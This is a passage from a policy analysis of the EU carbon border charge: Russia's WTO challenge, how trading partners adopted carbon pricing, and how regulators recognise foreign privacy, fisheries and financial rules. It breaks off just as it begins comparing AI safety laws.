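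Sanctions already restrict much of Russia's trade with the EU, so Russia has limited exports to protect through its WTO complaint against the carbon border charge. Its economy ministry says the complaint is partly meant to discourage other countries from adopting similar charges (Interfax, *Russia's WTO case against EU over carbon border mechanism*, 2025).

The EU refused to hold consultations because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and blocked the first request for a panel in July 2026. A member can block a panel only once, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), and WTO members set up the panel on 25 September. The EU will take part but deal only with the panel, not with Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026).

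Eighteen other WTO members, including China, India, Brazil and the United States, reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to the Thai news report *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (bangkokbiznews, 2026). Third parties can present arguments to the panel, so countries that rely on standards could raise the crediting rule without bringing their own case.

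Part of Russia's case, which has little to do with crediting, is that free allowances in the EU ETS are a banned export subsidy. Garg explains that a sector can qualify for free allowances if an indicator combining its trade and its emissions exceeds 0.2. Russia says the benefit depends partly on exporting, because the trade figure includes exports. But the figure also includes imports, so a sector that exports nothing could qualify if it faced enough foreign competition.

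The panel may not examine the crediting rule in much detail. Article 9 has been law since 2023, but the Commission published the regulation that implements it almost two months after the panel was set up. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' commentary on the early stage of the case, *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*, suggested that Russia might be able to include later CBAM laws in its panel request. It is less certain that Russia could add a regulation published after that request.

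### What a ruling could achieve

Normally, a WTO member that loses a case must change the offending measure within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. The loser doesn't have to refund charges it has already collected.

This system depends on members adopting the panel's report, which they can't do while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal to start filling the vacancies, which other members had made for the 102nd time, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A losing government can therefore stop a ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can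 hear, known as an appeal "into the void".

The EU appealed two panel reports in cases brought by Indonesia, one on biodiesel duties in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025) and one on steel duties two months later (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025). The EU could also appeal if Russia won. Even a binding ruling might not help Russian exporters, because the EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its security.

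Some other countries could take a claim further than Russia can. The EU belongs to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves. It has 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), which names China and Brazil among them but not Russia. If the panel in Russia's case found the crediting rule discriminatory, China or Brazil could bring the same claim, and the EU couldn't block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

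## How trading partners have responded

Many of the EU's trading partners have planned or introduced carbon prices since the EU announced the CBAM in 2019, without waiting for the WTO to rule on it and often while still objecting to it. The United States, which has no national carbon price, has pressed for special treatment instead.

### The spread of carbon pricing

Using World Bank data, Fischer and Mehling report that the number of carbon pricing schemes outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019 to 57 in August 2025. The growth followed the CBAM's announcement, but these figures don't establish that the CBAM caused it. The count also gives a small carbon tax the same weight as a national carbon market.

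Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, argue that the CBAM led several governments to speed up their carbon pricing plans. The World Bank alone had spent well over $100 million helping countries prepare for carbon pricing, but few had adopted it. Then several governments sped up plans that had dragged on for years, often with start dates that matched the CBAM's. The Turkish government says in one of its programmes that the country's emissions trading system will be compatible with the CBAM. Press reports quoting officials or businesses name the CBAM as a driver in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Thailand, Vietnam and elsewhere.

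This is decent evidence of influence, but a government may also blame the EU for an unpopular tax it wanted anyway. The list of responses may also be too broad. It includes Uruguay, which turned an existing excise tax on petrol into a carbon price, but that does little for a steel or cement exporter.

*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses a statistical test to compare 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 by how much of their trade is exposed to the CBAM. More exposed countries announced significantly more carbon pricing policies after 2019. On average, one extra percentage point of exposure raises the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%.

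The comparison helps rule out causes that affected every country alike, such as the Paris Agreement, but it is less effective at ruling out causes that were stronger in the exposed countries. Türkiye and Ukraine, for example, trade heavily with the EU and are candidates to join it, which would require them to adopt EU climate law. The effect is also concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

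Timothé Beaufils, Joschka Wanner and Leonie Wenz use a simulation instead. In the version described in the Potsdam Institute's *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), the EU's trading partners each choose between paying the border charge and adopting their own carbon price. The model uses trade data for 43 countries and 56 economic sectors. With an EU carbon price of $100 per tonne, the model gives these cuts in annual global emissions:

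| Scenario | Cut in carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| EU carbon price only | 305 million tonnes |
| With the border charge | 399 million tonnes |
| With the border charge and other countries' responses | 691 million tonnes |

Only Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopt a carbon price in response, but this increases the global emissions cut by 73%. China would join only if the carbon price were below $20. *The Potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to Foster Climate Cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that extending the CBAM to more goods could bring in every country except China, India and Russia.

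The simulation shows that the incentive could be strong enough to change policy, not that it has done so. Its predictions also don't match events especially well, since Beaufils himself gives Brazil and Türkiye as examples of countries responding to the CBAM, and neither is among the four countries the model predicted would respond.

Supporters of the CBAM often compare the emissions it covers directly with those it covers indirectly, through carbon pricing in other countries. The imports it charges account for only 0.15% to 0.6% of global emissions. Mehling and colleagues calculate that new schemes in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam, and the extension of China's carbon market to industry, could cover another 12.5%. They assume the schemes will cover cement, chemicals, metals and, except in China, electricity generation.

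The 12.5% figure is for potential coverage, though, and a tonne priced at €1 counts as much as one priced at €75. The figure also includes schemes that might have gone ahead without the CBAM, as Mehling and colleagues acknowledge.

Together, the studies make it likely that the CBAM sped up carbon pricing, but they can't show by how much. They also don't isolate the effect of refusing to credit regulation. That would require a comparison with a border charge that credited both carbon prices and regulation, and the EU has only tried crediting carbon prices.

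### Keeping the revenue at home

Mehling and colleagues think that Article 9, the deduction for foreign carbon prices, probably changed governments' minds. A domestic carbon price lets a country's treasury keep part of the money that would otherwise all go to the EU through the charge on its exports. Finance ministries and exporters that had opposed carbon pricing therefore have a reason to support it.

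The size of this incentive depends on how much a country sells to the EU. Suppose a country makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year, with 2 million tonnes of emissions, and sells 5% of the steel to the EU. A carbon tax of €30 per tonne of emissions raises €60 million. Of this, €3 million falls on steel bound for the EU and would otherwise have gone to the EU budget. The other €57 million is a new cost for the country's steelmakers or their customers.

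For most countries, the CBAM alone is a weak reason to tax a whole industry. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026) find in *Greening at the border* that it has a limited effect on trade costs overall, but that some suppliers, especially of iron, steel and aluminium, face much higher costs. Some of the most exposed countries are poor. Iron and steel made up 30.8% of Zambia's exports to the EU by value in 2021, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025). Yet lower-income countries have barely responded with carbon prices of their own, probably because they lack the administrative and fiscal capacity, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026).

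Crediting regulation would not create the same incentive. If the EU deducted the cost of meeting a performance standard from the charge, exporters would save money but their government would collect nothing. This supports the EU's refusal if the aim is to spread carbon pricing, but not if it is to encourage whichever policy cuts emissions best.

### Schemes shaped to earn the deduction

The government in the example could avoid the €57 million cost by taxing only the steel exported to the EU. It could set that tax at the full certificate price of €75.36 and collect about €7.5 million.

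Mehling and colleagues report that some trading partners had already raised the possibility of an export-only carbon price. A government could also refund a carbon tax without disclosing it, or rename an existing excise duty as one.

An export-only price would do little to prevent leakage. Fischer and Mehling argue that a producer's average carbon cost across all its output affects whether it stays in a market and how well it competes in other countries. In the example, that average would be only €3.77 per tonne of emissions, so an EU steelmaker paying the full price would still be at a disadvantage outside Europe. This is one reason the EU requires a scheme to cover both home sales and exports.

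A government can still meet that requirement by covering everyone with a low carbon price and giving away most of the allowances. Producers would pay little under such a scheme, so the deduction would be small. A government would therefore gain little by replacing a strict standard with one, especially as higher emissions would increase the border charge. The more likely harm is that a country with few trained officials uses their time on a carbon market that hardly affects emissions.

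### Three ways to close the price gap

Fischer and Mehling propose three ways for countries with a low carbon price to keep more of the revenue. If a country has a carbon price of €30 per tonne and gives plants 90% of their allowances free, a plant pays an average of €3 per tonne of emissions, which is €72.36 less than the certificate price.

A trading partner could charge exporters for their free allowances. The plant would then pay the full €30 on emissions from steel sold to the EU, which would cut the gap to €45.36. Raising the carbon price to the EU's level would close the gap. Plants selling at home would keep their free allowances, but a higher price would still give them more reason to cut each extra tonne of emissions.

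Trading partners could let exporters buy extra carbon credits. The deduction depends on the money paid, not on the tonnes the credits represent, so if a credit costs €15, the plant would need about three for each tonne of emissions to close the remaining €45.36. The money would pay for climate projects, possibly in other countries. Fischer and Mehling warn that this would weaken the incentive to raise the domestic carbon price.

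A trading partner could let its exporters pay more for carbon than domestic law requires, either by overpaying the carbon tax or by buying more allowances than they need. Extra demand for allowances could raise the price for every plant in the carbon market and lead to further emissions cuts, but only a fairly active market could absorb it.

Fischer and Mehling rate the options as follows:

| Option | Spread of carbon pricing | Revenue kept at home | Protection against leakage | Administrative complexity |
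|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for free allowances | Strong | High | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Extra credits | Weak to moderate | Partial | Moderate | High if the EU sets quality criteria |
| Extra tax or allowances | Moderate to strong | High | Moderate to strong | Low to moderate |

The ratings for leakage look generous given the paper's own argument about average costs. The three options mostly change who receives the money. They all equalise payments on steel sold in the EU, but the plant would still pay only about €3 per tonne on the emissions from everything else it makes, unless its government also withdrew free allowances from other sales or the carbon price rose.

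It is also uncertain whether the EU would accept these arrangements. The May 2026 draft required schemes to apply "without discrimination". Commenting on that draft, Fischer and Mehling asked the EU to clarify that governments could charge exporters more than other producers. They also preferred compulsory payments to voluntary ones, because compulsory payments fit the legal definition of a carbon price more easily. The adopted regulation requires home sales and exports to be treated alike, which may rule out some of these arrangements.

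### The United States

American exporters mostly have no carbon price to deduct. California has a carbon market, but the federal government has relied on regulation and subsidies. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States and the EU negotiated over a Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminium, which MIT's *Bridging the Divide* treats as one of three emerging models for cooperation on border charges. The United States wanted its climate regulation to count, but the EU continued to credit only carbon prices, and the talks ended without an agreement.

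The United States won a vaguer promise in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The statement notes American concerns about the treatment of small and medium-sized businesses, and commits the Commission to work towards "additional flexibilities in the CBAM implementation". It doesn't mention credit for regulation.

Elsewhere in the statement, the EU was more willing to take American rules into account. It promised to work on US concerns about applying its corporate due diligence law to companies from countries with "relevant high-quality regulations". The two sides also said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Neither commitment requires converting a regulation into a sum of money, which may be partly why they were easier to make.

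The dispute grew in 2026. In August, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, attacked the CBAM as a disguised tariff in a Financial Times article republished by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The same month, the United States threatened action over EU environmental and human rights rules that it said unfairly burdened American companies (Wälde 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*). By October, the US Trade Representative was examining whether the CBAM and its planned expansion harm American producers (Law360, *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*).

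The EU has also made the CBAM more flexible. In June 2026 member states backed a power for the Commission to exempt goods from the charge, but raised the financial threshold for using it (Makuch, 2026, *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch*). The December deal keeps a version of this power, although members of the European Parliament had tried to remove it (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). The Commission could use such a power to give relief without judging any country's climate policy, but American regulation still earns no deduction.

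### India

India has objected to the CBAM as a unilateral measure and announced in 2024 that it would challenge the charge at the WTO. It also raised the issue in trade negotiations with the EU. When those talks concluded in January 2026, the Indian government said it had secured a most-favoured-nation assurance that any flexibility the EU gives another country under the CBAM should also apply to India. This assurance could become valuable if the United States wins a concession, though it doesn't credit Indian regulation.

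India has built a scheme that other governments can recognise, the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme. The UK listed it for its border charge by September 2026, and the EU did so in November. Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* warns exporters that UK recognition does not exempt them, because they still have to prove what they paid. The same is true in the EU, so by late 2026 most Indian plants had probably won only small deductions.

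### China

China has mainly tried to take the dispute to international forums. In 2023 it proposed WTO discussions on the trade effects of environmental measures. At that year's UN climate summit, it joined Brazil, South Africa and India in asking to put "unilateral and coercive" trade measures on the agenda. The EU has kept discussing the CBAM with its partners but has not suspended it.

China has extended its carbon market to industries the CBAM covers. The EU now recognises that market, but Neder expects the deductions to be very small because of free allowances. Chinese green certificates, which companies buy to support renewable electricity, won't count towards them.

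The charge may still cost Chinese exporters less than the headline figures. EU prices should rise as EU producers lose their free allowances, and importers will benefit from the higher prices too. Neder estimates that the higher prices would reduce China's yearly cost after the full phase-in from €1,385 million to €935 million. If China sent only its cleanest products to the EU, its exporters would gain €147 million. They could therefore benefit far more from lower measured emissions than from a larger deduction.

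### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa objects to the EU unilaterally imposing its own carbon price on a developing economy. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report cites an estimate by the country's Presidential Climate Commission that the CBAM could affect 28,000 jobs and $2 billion of iron and steel exports. South Africa already had a carbon tax in 2019, but the tax includes a tax-free allowance, and companies can use offset credits to lower their bills further. The EU offers South Africa the ordinary deduction for carbon tax actually paid, with no special rate for developing countries.

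Brazil has opposed unilateral trade measures while developing its own carbon market. It proposed an Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at the UN climate summit it hosted in November 2025. The European Commission welcomes such initiatives as a sign that carbon pricing is spreading, and lists Brazil among the countries exploring or introducing their own border measures. Brazil's approach would make it easier to agree on future deductions, but it provides no way to get credit for regulation.

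### Border charges based on emissions intensity

Two bills in the US Congress would compare goods by emissions intensity (emissions per tonne of product), whether or not the exporting country has a carbon price. The Democratic-sponsored Clean Competition Act would charge both American and foreign producers for emissions above a benchmark based on the US average for the industry. The Republican-sponsored Foreign Pollution Fee Act would charge only imports, and the fee would be higher for goods that are more polluting relative to American ones.

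The three plants from the earlier example show the difference. Suppose the benchmark is 1.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the charge on each tonne above it equals the CBAM certificate price. (These numbers are invented, and the bills' actual formulas are more complicated.)

| Plant | Emissions | CBAM charge | Charge above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 2.0 tonnes | €150.72 | €22.61 |
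| Carbon tax of €30 | 2.0 tonnes | €90.72 | €22.61 |
| Performance standard | 1.5 tonnes | €113.04 | €0 |

The plant with the performance standard now has the lowest charge, and no official had to estimate what the standard cost. The taxed plant gets no credit for its tax. That may change, because the version of the Clean Competition Act introduced in December 2023 has a provision on recognising foreign "policies which impose explicit costs". Mehling and colleagues suggest that the EU's experience may have prompted this provision.

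An intensity charge gives a plant no reason to cut emissions further once it is below the benchmark. It would also do less to spread carbon pricing, because foreign governments could not divert revenue from the EU or US to themselves by taxing carbon. A country's average intensity depends on more than its policies. Most American steel is made by melting scrap in electric furnaces, which emits much less than making it from iron ore in blast furnaces, so a US benchmark would favour American steel even if American climate rules were weak.

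Resources' *Carbon Borders and Global Signals* cites a 2025 analysis finding that the two bills would shift trade towards cleaner producers. Some of that shift could come from plants cutting their emissions, but some could come from companies redirecting already clean steel, as with the CBAM.

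## How regulators compare foreign rules that have no price

A charge based on emissions intensity can reward foreign regulation without pricing it, but it still relies on comparing tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments also recognise foreign rules in many fields that have no such unit. They do this by issuing a comparability finding, an official decision that foreign rules achieve enough of what the home rules achieve to earn market access or relief. The EU issues these findings for privacy and financial rules, and the United States issues them for fishing rules that protect whales and dolphins.

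### Privacy rules and the Schrems cases

Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data abroad, because they could otherwise escape its privacy rules by moving the data. The European Commission can lift this restriction for a country by issuing an "adequacy decision". Companies can then send data there almost as freely as within the EU.

To qualify, a country must protect personal data to a level "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set this test in 2015. A country may use different means from the EU's, but they have to work in practice. The Commission looks for particular safeguards rather than comparing the number of privacy violations in each place. These safeguards include limits on government surveillance, an independent regulator, and a remedy for Europeans whose data an agency has misused.

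The evidence is mostly foreign laws, court decisions and official promises. The evidence for the current US decision includes "commitment letters" from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American companies' privacy promises (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

The Court of Justice has twice struck down an adequacy decision for the United States, both times after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The first arrangement, Safe Harbour, dated from 2000 and let American companies certify that they followed a set of privacy principles. In 2015 the Court objected that US security agencies could override those principles and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

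In 2016 the Commission accepted a replacement, the Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield too in 2020, because US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

The United States then changed its rules. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes an executive order of October 2022 that strengthened privacy safeguards in surveillance. It also describes a regulation that created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission accepted a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, on the basis of these changes in July 2023.

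Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new decision. The court refused in September 2025, holding that the United States ensured adequate protection when the Commission adopted the decision. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) objects to the use of this date, because the Court of Justice had previously assessed the law and facts as they stood at the time of the appeal. The date matters because the US administration changed in January 2025, and much of the arrangement depends on an executive order that a president can revoke.

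Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, and the case was still pending in November 2026. Another part of the arrangement became less secure in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), which counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw it.

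According to Duball, the joint board of the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the decision. In November a Commission official said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the arrangement, not government access to data. A US official said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. That may well be true today, but EU law requires an independent regulator, and a regulator can lose its independence before its work visibly changes.

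An adequacy decision can be limited to part of a country's economy. The US decision applies only to data sent to certified organisations, as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) notes, and there are more than 3,700 of them. But certification does not exempt a company from national surveillance law. When the Court struck down the Privacy Shield, every participating company immediately lost the right to rely on it to receive EU data, however carefully it had handled that data.

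Companies without an adequacy decision to rely on can still use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Since 2020 the sender has had to check whether the recipient's national law lets it keep that promise. Each company therefore has to do part of the assessment that the Commission would otherwise have done once for everyone.

The Commission must review its adequacy decisions at least every four years. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2026* (2026), for example, concerns the first review of the decision on South Korea. The Commission can also suspend, repeal or narrow a decision at any time, but it didn't withdraw either of the earlier US decisions. The Court struck down Safe Harbour after 15 years and the Privacy Shield after four, so for most of two decades companies relied on findings that turned out to be invalid.

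### Dolphins as a countable harm

Fishing gear often kills whales, dolphins and seals by accident, which is known as bycatch. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure more marine mammals than US standards allow, so the regulator can count deaths and serious injuries.

Under a 2016 US regulation, a foreign programme to reduce bycatch must be "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, a standard much like the one in the revised turtle rules from the shrimp dispute. A completely different programme can pass if it achieves comparable results, according to the US fisheries agency's internal memorandum on its first full set of decisions (Cole 2025, *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings*).

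The agency measures those results against a bycatch limit, the number of animals that people can remove from a population each year while still letting it recover or stay healthy:

**bycatch limit = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor**

Suppose at least 1,000 dolphins live off a country's coast, their number can grow by at most 4% a year, and the recovery factor, a safety margin, is 0.5. The limit uses half the maximum growth rate, so it is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10 dolphins a year. If three fisheries kill 5, 4 and 3 dolphins in a year, their total of 12 exceeds the limit, although none exceeds it alone. The long-term US goal is a tenth of the limit, here one dolphin a year.

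Foreign governments had to report each fishery's gear and location, the mammals present, the average number killed each year, any monitoring and the relevant laws. Many had never studied the problem. The agency supplied published population estimates to governments that had none, and let them enter "unknown" for limits they hadn't calculated. Where evidence was missing, the agency could draw conclusions from similar fisheries elsewhere.

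As a result, the agency often judged risk instead of comparing two numbers. It looked most closely at dangerous gear, such as gillnets, used where endangered or fast-declining species live, and asked whether the government required monitoring or protective measures. A country also had to ban fishermen from deliberately killing marine mammals, or show that its exports didn't involve such killing.

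Foreign governments had to match an American programme that itself varies from fishery to fishery. Cole points out that US law doesn't require the agency to close a domestic fishery that exceeds the limit, and that the agency weighs costs and available technology when it decides what to require. Only six US plans to reduce bycatch are in force, covering 32 populations.

The assessment covered about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations. NOAA Fisheries (2025) announced the results at the end of August 2025, and Cole gives the trade figures:

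| Decision | Nations | Seafood exports to the United States in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All fisheries accepted | 89 | About $13 billion |
| Some fisheries refused | 34 | About $11.8 billion, including about $3.6 billion linked to refused fisheries |
| All fisheries refused after an application | 8 | About $12.8 million |
| All fisheries refused because the nation didn't apply | 4 | About 0.4% of US seafood imports, nearly all from Venezuela |

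In all, the agency refused 240 fisheries in 46 nations, just under 10% of those it assessed, and the United States banned their fish from 1 January 2026. A refusal can also affect fisheries in the same country that passed, because their products need a signed certificate of admissibility if they fall in the affected tariff categories (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2025).

Each fishery either passes or fails, and a country can pass for some fisheries and fail for others. The 2025 findings last until the end of 2029, and a country can reapply for a refused fishery at any time. The status list in NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* shows that New Caledonia, Grenada, Ireland and Suriname no longer had any refused fisheries by June 2026.

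The 2016 regulation gave foreign fisheries a five-year exemption, which the agency extended three times. The agency finally kept to a timetable because in January 2025 it had settled a lawsuit brought by environmental groups.

### The fisheries findings in court

Importers and environmental groups have both challenged the findings. In October 2025 seafood companies sued over import bans that their *Complaint* (2025) calls "sweeping". Later that month the US Court of International Trade suspended the planned ban on swimming crab from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam while the agency reconsidered.

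In May 2026, after receiving more information, the agency accepted the crab fisheries of every country except the Philippines. Environmental groups had sued to stop the imports, but the court dismissed their case because the new findings had made it moot, according to SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports*. Three of the groups had filed another case against the agency that May (Center for Biological Diversity, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

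A longer dispute concerns New Zealand's critically endangered Māui dolphin. The agency found New Zealand's protections comparable in 2020, but in November 2022 the court ordered a ban on several kinds of fish from two of its fisheries. The agency issued a new favourable finding in January 2024, and the court lifted the ban that April.

In August 2025 the court struck down the 2024 finding as well. Choe-Groves (2025), in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, called the agency's explanation "a cursory seven-page document". The agency had relied on New Zealand's bycatch limit of one dolphin without saying what period it covered. New Zealand's government had also answered "no" in its application when asked whether it had an overarching regulation aimed at bringing bycatch close to zero, and the agency had ignored that answer.

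The victory had little practical effect, because the agency's 2025 findings replaced the one the court had struck down, and the court dismissed the rest of the case. The agency published another favourable finding in March 2026, and the campaigners sued again. In July, Choe-Groves (2026) let that case continue but refused to order a new ban in the meantime (*Opinion and Order*). The campaigners complain that each new finding ends the challenge to the previous one.

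It is also unclear how much the 17-month ban helped the dolphins. A New Zealand official told the court that the government changed none of its fishing measures on that coast during the ban. The United States buys only about 8% of New Zealand's exports of wild-caught finfish, so the loss was probably bearable. The campaigners reply that New Zealand had sped up earlier protections when threatened with a ban.

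### Financial rules and the Commission's discretion

EU financial law contains about 40 provisions that let the Commission declare another country's rules equivalent to the EU's. The benefits differ by subject. One decision may let foreign clearing houses serve EU banks, while another may lower the capital EU banks must hold against certain foreign assets.

The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) sets out its general policy. Foreign rules and supervision don't have to be identical to the EU's, but they must achieve the same outcomes "in full", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019). The Commission also expects stronger assurances from countries whose financial systems have a large effect on the EU, so the same rules might be good enough for a small financial centre but not for London.

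Much of the evidence comes from talks with the foreign authorities, and EU financial supervisors help assess it where relevant (CDE Almería's *Financial services Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* describes the process). An outcome such as financial stability is hard to observe because a weakly supervised clearing house can look safe until it fails. In practice, officials therefore have to judge the rules and the supervisors who apply them.

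The Commission assesses a country's rules on one subject at a time, so it can find them equivalent for auditors but not for stock exchanges. It can suspend or withdraw an equivalence decision, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019) notes that it can allow a transition period first. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2019)349* (2019) warns that relying on an outdated finding "may bring new risks to the EU financial system".

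An equivalence finding can become outdated even if the foreign country changes nothing. In July 2019 the Commission withdrew equivalence for the credit rating agency rules of Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its own rules and theirs no longer matched.

Some decisions expire. Since Brexit, UK clearing houses have relied on temporary decisions, the latest of which runs until June 2028. In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges for one year and tied any extension to progress on a broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU. It extended the decision once, by six months, and let it lapse in June 2019 when the treaty talks stalled, though it had not found that Swiss supervision had got worse. The European Parliament had already remarked on the "clear political dimension" of the decision.

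### Graded deductions and yes-or-no findings

The CBAM can credit a plant for a carbon price of €10 or €50 because a charge in euros can be reduced by any amount, whereas regulators usually either grant or refuse permission to sell fish or receive data.

| System | What officials assess | Result | What can pass or fail separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAM deduction | Carbon price effectively paid | A sum of money | Each plant's payment |
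| Data adequacy | Legal safeguards and how they work | Yes or no | A country, or certain organisations in it |
| Marine mammals | Effectiveness of bycatch rules | Yes or no | A fishery |
| Financial equivalence | Outcomes of rules and supervision | Yes or no | A country's rules on one subject |

A yes-or-no finding creates uneven incentives. Suppose a regulator strictly applied the limit of 10 dolphins from the earlier example. A country that cut its yearly kills from 40 to 11 would still get no market access. Cutting one more would give it full access, and it would then have no trade reason to cut the other 10. A deduction for a carbon price, by contrast, grows with every euro paid, up to the certificate price.

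Mistakes also have larger consequences when rules have no price. If an official overstates a carbon payment by €1 per tonne, the border charge is too low by the same amount. But an error of one or two dolphins can open or close a market worth millions of dollars. Because so much depends on one decision, exporters and campaigners have good reason to go to court, and regulators are tempted to delay.

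Assessing smaller units reduces the problem. If the fisheries agency had judged whole nations, it would have had to either ban all fish from the 34 nations with mixed results or overlook their worst fisheries. But judging fisheries individually took about 2,500 decisions instead of 135. It also works only where the harm stays within the unit. A dangerous gillnet fishery doesn't make a country's oyster farms more dangerous, but a surveillance law affects nearly every company that holds data.

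### Are the findings really political bargains?

A sceptic could say that governments first decide whom they want to trade with and then write a finding to match. The Swiss case fits this well, as does some of the data-protection history. The Commission has accepted the United States three times, and noyb calls the third arrangement largely a copy of the two that the Court struck down. In the fisheries decisions, the countries that lost all access sold very little seafood to the United States. One of them was Russia, whose seafood was already kept out by a separate US ban.

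The partial refusals are harder for the sceptic to explain. They affected fisheries in China, Mexico, South Korea, Taiwan and other significant trading partners. The linked trade was worth $3.6 billion, about 14% of US seafood imports, though this is an upper estimate because the tariff categories also include fish from accepted fisheries. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group, complains in *Marine Mammal Protection Act* that the agency let foreign fleets off too easily, while importers sued, arguing that it had been too strict. The decisions may still have been wrong, but they didn't simply favour either side.

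The two Schrems judgments are stronger evidence that the EU's assessment of foreign privacy rules is not just a way to please trading partners. The Commission had strong commercial reasons to keep data flowing to the United States, but the Court twice struck down its decisions allowing this. The second judgment also led the US government to change its surveillance rules.

The difference seems to depend on who can challenge a finding and on what grounds. Schrems could cite a right in EU law and a US surveillance law that breached it. New Zealand's dolphin campaigners could cite a statutory goal of near-zero deaths and the government's own answer on a form. Swiss stock exchanges had no comparable rule to rely on, because the Commission has wide discretion over whether to grant equivalence. A challenge doesn't require a countable harm, as the privacy cases show, but a countable harm makes a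 weak finding easier to expose.

A successful challenge may change little if the court mainly faults the regulator's explanation. The Court of International Trade did this, so the agency could reach the same conclusion again with a longer explanation. The Court of Justice found fault with American law itself, and the United States had to offer something new.

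## What could serve as a common measure for AI safety rules

Fisheries officials could count dead dolphins. When the EU designed the CBAM, it could measure the tonnes of carbon dioxide a plant emits and the money the plant pays for them, yet it still refused to convert regulation into a carbon price. Governments have no agreed unit for the harm a dangerous AI model might do, and developers don't pay for each unit of risk they create. A group of countries that wanted to credit a foreign AI safety regime would therefore have no payment to deduct.

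The purpose also differs. The CBAM credits what a producer has paid because it exists to equalise costs, but countries that want safer AI have no reason to credit spending that doesn't make AI safer. Suppose one country makes each developer spend €50 million on a licence application that nobody reads, and another makes each developer spend €5 million on tests that find a serious flaw in time to fix it. A rule modelled on the CBAM would give the first country ten times as much credit as the second, even though its licence application did nothing for safety.

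Cost would still matter a little, because developers might move to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow. But if the cheaper rules work just as well, the group loses some business but is no less safe. It needs to worry only if they are also weaker, and it has to measure safety to find that out.

All this is inferred from the carbon case. The measures discussed here were mostly proposed to slow AI development or decide when a model is safe to release, not to compare countries' laws.

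### What four AI laws require

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed binding rules for the most capable AI models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the others already apply. Each law uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help decide which models or developers it covers.

| Law | Coverage | Main duties | What officials can do |
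|---|---|---|---|
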